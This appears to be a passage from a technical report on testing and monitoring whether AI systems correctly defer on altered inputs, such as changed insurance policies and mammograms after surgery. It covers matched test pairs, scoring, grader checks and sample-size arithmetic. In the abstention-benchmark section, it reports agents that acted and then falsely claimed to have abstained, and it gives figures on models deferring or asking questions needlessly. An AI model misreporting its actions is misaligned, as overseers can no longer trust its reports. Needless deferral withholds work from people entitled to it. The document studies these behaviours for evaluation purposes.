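A model trained to defer at lumpectomy scars may not defer at a new type of implant. Performance can fall even when the kind of intervention stays the same, as it did with PatchCon. Its score was 32.6% on all test pairs but 24.0% on pairs whose vulnerabilities did not appear in the data used to develop it. On 111 pairs from vulnerabilities published more than a year after the newest in that data, the score was 16.2%.

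PatchCon still got more of these new pairs right than any other model tested, but it also reversed more. It got 18 right and reversed 12, a difference of 6, compared with 12 for DELTA. Lu and colleagues caution against reading much into differences on so few pairs, but PatchCon no longer had the clear advantage it had shown on the original test.

Training models to abstain has had mixed results on new material. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which abstention learned from example responses carried over poorly to other subjects, and later training could erode it. Mohamadi and colleagues found that abstention learned on one set of medical questions carried over to another, but both sets consist of medical exam questions. STT-Agent-4B had a similar advantage because the same language model generated its training tasks and its test.

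A system could rely less on having seen similar changes before if it compared its answer with the evidence. *Twin Worlds* (2026) bases abstention on whether a model's output is consistent with the context it receives. Suppose someone changes a loan contract's grace period from 90 days to 30, and the model still answers 90. Such a check could catch the conflict without training on edited contracts, but only because the new period is in the text.

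## Testing whether a model defers when it should

A test of deferral needs both cases the model should hand over and similar cases it should decide itself. If the test has only the first kind, a model that defers every case gets a perfect score. Developers can build both kinds from one original case by changing a single fact at a time. In the insurance example from the section on agents, a customer claims 900 with a deductible of 100, and the agent has read a policy limit of 1,000. Matched versions of that case could look like this.

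| What happens after the agent reads the policy | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Approve 800 |
| The limit on another customer's policy drops | Approve 800 |
| The limit on this policy drops to 600 | Approve 600 |
| Two undated versions of this policy appear, with limits of 600 and 1,000 | Defer and report the contradiction |
| The limit on this policy disappears, with the note "under review" | Defer |

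The second row is a control in which the change is irrelevant. A model that defers whenever it detects a change fails the second and third rows. A model that ignores changes gets only the first two rows right, and a model that always uses the latest value but never defers gets the first three right.

A model should pass a set only if all its responses are right. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to 263 pairs of agent tasks, in which a single change makes one task in each pair wrong to carry out. An agent that treats both versions alike passes no pairs, as with pairs of vulnerable and patched code.

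In the clinic test, Kadu and colleagues moved an unrelated session in three extra runs. Opus 5 still booked correctly in all three, but three runs are too few to show how often it would overreact to irrelevant changes. Such changes are easy to make in other inputs too. An image editor can remove the side marker from a chest X-ray, as in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026).

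### Agreeing on the correct response

Developers should write down the correct response to each version before they run a model, so that the results can't influence the scoring. Turk did this for the cancer charts, but the scoring rules gave no credit to a model that rightly treated an incoherent chart as unreliable. The list of correct responses therefore has to include pointing out that the record contradicts itself.

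People may disagree about when a system should defer. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students decided whether an agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse in each of 156 scenarios. They agreed unanimously on 79, split two to one on 70, and each chose a different response on the other seven. With altered inputs, the change often determines the correct response, since the value of a limit, such as 600, isn't a matter of opinion. Where it doesn't, developers can report the disputed cases separately.

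Agreement with human judges is also a weak measure on its own. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for certain phrases and risky words. It agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of 48 matched pairs (19%), each designed to vary one feature, such as whether the user can undo a deletion. The models responded to the change in 46% to 71% of the pairs.

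The pairs also need checking. In 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility, the edit had also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Removing the flawed pairs reduced the measured effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol from 41.7 to 12.0 percentage points and raised the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 to 100 points.

The way a test offers deferral also affects how often a model defers. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that an explicit option to abstain made medical models more cautious, far more than changes to the questions did. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that the wording of that option affects how often models choose it. In Pochampally's test, asking the same questions in five equivalent ways changed the rate at which a model chose to act by 4 to 53 points, depending on the model. Every model also checked with the user less often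 when it had to carry out the task than when it only judged a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A test of an agent should therefore let it act in a simulated environment.

### Measuring deferral

To score a deferral, testers need to know what the model would have answered if it hadn't deferred. They can run each case with and without the option to defer. A deferral is useful if the model's answer without that option is wrong, and needless if it is right. Answers can vary from run to run, so testers should repeat both versions.

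In this invented example, a model handles 1,000 cases. It would get 60 of the 200 altered cases and 40 of the 800 unaltered ones wrong. The table compares four rules. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides itself.

| Rule | Would-be errors deferred | Would-be correct answers deferred | Coverage | Error rate on decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer nothing | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100% | 10.0% |
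| Defer 100 cases at random | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 90% | 10.0% |
| Defer 100 cases, half of them errors | 50 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 90% | 5.6% |
| Defer every altered case | 60 of 100 | 140 of 900 | 80% | 5.0% |

The random rule shows why the number of deferrals alone is weak evidence that a model defers when it should. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) likewise points out that how often models abstain when grading medical answers doesn't show whether they abstain on their likely errors.

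*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) calculates the error rate by dividing wrong decisions by all cases, including the deferred ones. On that measure, deferring 10% of cases at random would lower the measured error rate from 10% to 9% without improving the model's decisions.

Deferring every altered case gives the lowest error rate. It prevents 10 more errors than the selective rule but requires 100 more deferrals. If the person who takes over always decides correctly, deferring every altered case is better only when an error is more than ten times as bad as a deferral.

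The two rules also differ in coverage, so their error rates are hard to compare directly. To compare them, testers plot error against coverage. They rank the cases by how strongly the model tends towards deferral, defer them one at a time starting with the strongest, and plot the error rate on the remaining cases. The curve shows the error rate the selective rule would have if it also deferred 200 cases.

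That depends on where its remaining errors are. Suppose it deferred cases from the two groups as follows.

| Inputs | Would-be errors deferred | Would-be correct answers deferred | Cases decided | Error rate on decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 45 of 60 | 35 of 140 | 120 | 12.5% |
| Unaltered | 5 of 40 | 15 of 760 | 780 | 4.5% |
| All | 50 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 900 | 5.6% |

If the rule deferred another 100 of the altered cases, even at random, it would catch 12 or 13 more errors. Its error rate would then be about 4.7% at 80% coverage, slightly below the blanket rule's 5.0%.

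The table also shows why testers should report the groups separately. A user who saw only the overall 5.6% wouldn't know that the model still gets one in eight of its decisions on altered inputs wrong. The overall figure also changes with the mix of cases. For any group, the error rate on decided cases is

$$\frac{e(1-s)}{e(1-s) + (1-e)(1-o)},$$

where $e$ is the error rate without deferral, $s$ is the share of would-be errors deferred and $o$ is the share of would-be correct answers deferred. A matched test often contains as many altered as unaltered inputs. With that mix, the selective rule would have an overall error rate of 7.5%, even if it did exactly as well within each group. A hospital should therefore take the results for each group and weight them by its own share of altered inputs.

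### When the test is at fault

A model can fail a case because the test is broken. If an update to the insurance policy never takes effect, an agent that approves 800 is right, but the grader will mark it wrong. EnvOS, the test software by Kadu and colleagues, checks for faults like this before it scores an agent.

The first check is whether the change happened only once, after the agent had read the old value, and only in the intended record. Edits to documents need a similar check. Turk's program tried to delete biomarker results from 153 charts, but in 73 of them the deletion changed nothing. Turk left those out because models would otherwise have scored zero for giving the same advice about the same chart.

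The second check is whether the model received the intended information. EnvOS records separately that the server sent a page and that the model received it, but neither record shows that the model understood it. Kadu and colleagues also planned a version of the insurance test in which the agent would work only from screenshots. They stopped before running any model because content didn't fit on the screen in 18 of 144 page checks, and 4 of 404 values were unreadable.

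The task must also remain solvable after the change, so a script that follows a correct route has to complete every case. A script that has a deliberate weakness, such as relying on the old value, has to fail. If the customer claims only 500, for example, the right amount is 400 under either limit, so an agent that never noticed the lower limit would pass.

Finally, the grader has to distinguish correct runs from incorrect ones. Kadu and colleagues tested theirs on deliberately corrupted records of runs, for example with the policy change moved to before the agent's first reading. In one set, a GPT-6 chat with no access to the grader's code designed the cases, and the researchers implemented them. The grader accepted all 10 intact records as clean and none of the 26 corrupted ones.

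The grader did much worse on a set that a Gemini agent both designed and generated. It caught 25 of 39 corrupted records, accepted 12 as clean, and rejected 3 of 16 intact ones. The researchers dispute 19 of the expected verdicts in this set, so the true error rate is uncertain. Still, a grader's results on faults that its developers helped construct may be a poor guide to how it does on other faults.

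EnvOS determines whether a run is valid before checking its outcome. The researchers can replace a run if the model's provider had an outage, but a run counts as a failure if the agent uses up its allowed actions. Fixing this rule in advance prevents them from discarding inconvenient failures. Such precautions are worthwhile even for a careful team, since Kadu and colleagues found 11 defects during development, seven of them after they had already scored at least one run with the faulty code.

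### Realistic pairs of images

Real pairs of medical images are hard to collect because, as *MieDB-100k* (2026) points out, nobody can capture both versions at the same moment. Image-editing models can create the missing image. *PRISM* (2025) describes a model that adds medical devices to chest X-rays and removes them, and *MedDiME* (2026) tests another on removing pacemakers. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), Garcia, Mourão and colleagues erased suspicious areas from mammograms and filled them with generated normal tissue. Radiologists found the results about as realistic as the original images.

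An ideal test set has four versions of each image, covering every combination of disease present or absent and trace of the intervention present or absent. For chest X-rays, the two most informative versions are a collapsed lung without a drain and a healthy lung with one.

An editing model can have the same bias as the model under test. *RadEdit* (2023) describes an attempt to remove a collapsed lung from an X-ray and keep the chest drain. Without a mask to limit the area it could change, the editor also removed the drain. It had apparently learned that collapsed lungs and drains appear together, so it couldn't produce the image needed for the test, a healthy lung with a drain.

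Masks reduce this problem, and testers can check that nothing outside the mask has changed. *MedEBench* (2025) does this by measuring how similar the original and edited images are outside the mask. But a mask can't guarantee that the area inside it is correct. *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation* (2025) warns that realistic-looking edits can hide anatomical errors that mislead both doctors and models.

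The editing may also leave marks that a model reacts to. Testers can control for this by having the editor redraw a patch of ordinary tissue of the same size. If this also changes the model's answer, the pacemaker isn't the cause.

A lumpectomy scar is probably harder to edit in a mammogram than a pacemaker, because the operation also changes the shape of the surrounding breast. So a test for scars still needs real images of women who have had the surgery, with their earlier mammograms where available.

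### What abstention benchmarks have found

The conflicting evidence category in *AgentAbstain* comes close to testing deferral on altered inputs, though no benchmark described here was designed to do so. In one task, an agent has to write a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The year is 2024 in the file's own data but 2025 in the official registry. The agent should point out the conflict before it writes anything.

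The table shows percentages for three of the 17 models and for the average. In the last two columns, a pair counts only if the model got both tasks right.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both, all categories | Both, conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 | 26.7 |
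| Average of 17 models | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 | 28 |

Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 had nearly the same overall score, but Gemini more often acted when it shouldn't have, and Opus more often failed to do tasks it should have done. The test predates GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, so current models may do better.

In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures to abstain occurred after a tool had already returned evidence of the problem to the agent. In 2.6% of all runs that called for abstention, the agent acted anyway and then claimed to have abstained. Liu and colleagues therefore check the agent's actions as well as its final message.

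Models show a similar tendency to answer on medical benchmarks. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the right option from 250 exam questions and left another 250 intact. Five models chose a wrong option in 55% to 81% of the altered questions, although the instructions allowed them to abstain. A prompt that encouraged caution lowered the average rate from about 70% to 48%. Four of the models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions. Grok 3 lost more, but its rate of wrong answers on the altered questions also fell the most, from 75% to 29%.

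When patients' questions lacked necessary context, models in the same study answered 73% to 96% of those that seemed low-risk and 5% to 36% of those that seemed urgent. An altered input often looks ordinary, so models may answer it instead of deferring, as they usually did with the low-risk questions.

Models can also ask too many questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) notes that an agent with fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. Yang and Wu gave models the evidence on 50 synthetic patients in four stages. At the last stage, Qwen 3.8 27B still requested more information for half of the patients, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The models had no indication that the record was complete, so some of these requests were reasonable.

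Newer models have improved on factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully correct, including refusals. The rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. It is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

This measure doesn't penalise over-deferral. In the example with 1,000 cases, deferring every altered input would give a rate of 17% (40 of 240). The selective rule would give a worse rate, 33% (50 of 150), although it makes far fewer needless deferrals. A model that never answered would score a perfect 0%. The benchmark reports accuracy alongside the rate, and users should read the two together.

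More encouragingly, when Pochampally gave three models explicit rules for when to ask, the models followed them almost perfectly (97% to 100%). A hospital that already knows which altered inputs its system should hand over could state that as a rule, as long as the system can recognize those inputs.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a model makes no errors in a test. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of getting $n$ independent cases right in a row would be $0.99^n$. This falls below 5% at

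$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 299.$$

About 300 cases without an error are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. The test needs about 475 cases if the model makes one error and about 630 if it makes two.

Only decided cases count towards this total. If a model defers on 40% of altered inputs, testing it takes 500 such inputs to reach 300 decisions. Separate claims about implants, lumpectomies and clips require 300 decisions each. Showing that a tool misses fewer than 1% of cancers takes 300 cancers, or about 38,000 mammograms of women who have had breast surgery, at the Johns Hopkins rate.

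Measuring the share of would-be errors that a model defers also takes many inputs, because only the errors count toward the estimate. Estimating a share near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 errors. At the error rates in the example with 1,000 cases, 320 altered inputs would produce that many errors, but it would take 1,920 unaltered ones.

Testers can use fewer cases if they compare two systems, or two ways of presenting a change, on matched pairs. A sign test uses only the pairs in which one condition succeeds and the other fails. If all of these favour the same condition, six are enough for significance at the 5% level. Gemini's improvement in the insurance test was not quite significant (p = 0.0625) because there were only five such pairs, all in its favour.

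Several versions of one original aren't independent cases, though. If a model misreads a function, it may get all five versions wrong for the same reason. Yang and Wu's 200 test cases come from only 50 patients, so they calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole patients.

### Monitoring by procedure history

Testing has to continue after deployment, because hospitals get new scanners and manufacturers update their models. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that some models overestimate their own accuracy and others underestimate it, so a deferral threshold that suits one version may not suit the next.

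A hospital can track the same measures every month for women with earlier surgery, women with only a clip and women with neither. Johns Hopkins screens about 380 women with earlier surgery a month, and about 24 of them get an elevated score. In most months, that number would vary between about 14 and 33 by chance alone. If an update raised the rate of elevated scores by half, the count would rise to about 35, which staff could notice within a month or two. A rise in missed cancers would take much longer to detect, since only about three of these women a month have cancer.

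If people review only the cases a tool defers, nobody will see its errors in the cases it decides. The hospital should also send a random sample of the decided cases to a radiologist who has the earlier images. If a tool decided all the altered mammograms at Johns Hopkins and radiologists checked one in ten, they would have checked 300 in about four months. Their readings would be provisional, because some cancers become apparent later.

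The log should include the patient history the tool had when it made each decision, not just the history the hospital has now. If a clerk adds a missing lumpectomy to the chart a month later, the tool will appear to have ignored an operation it had no record of.
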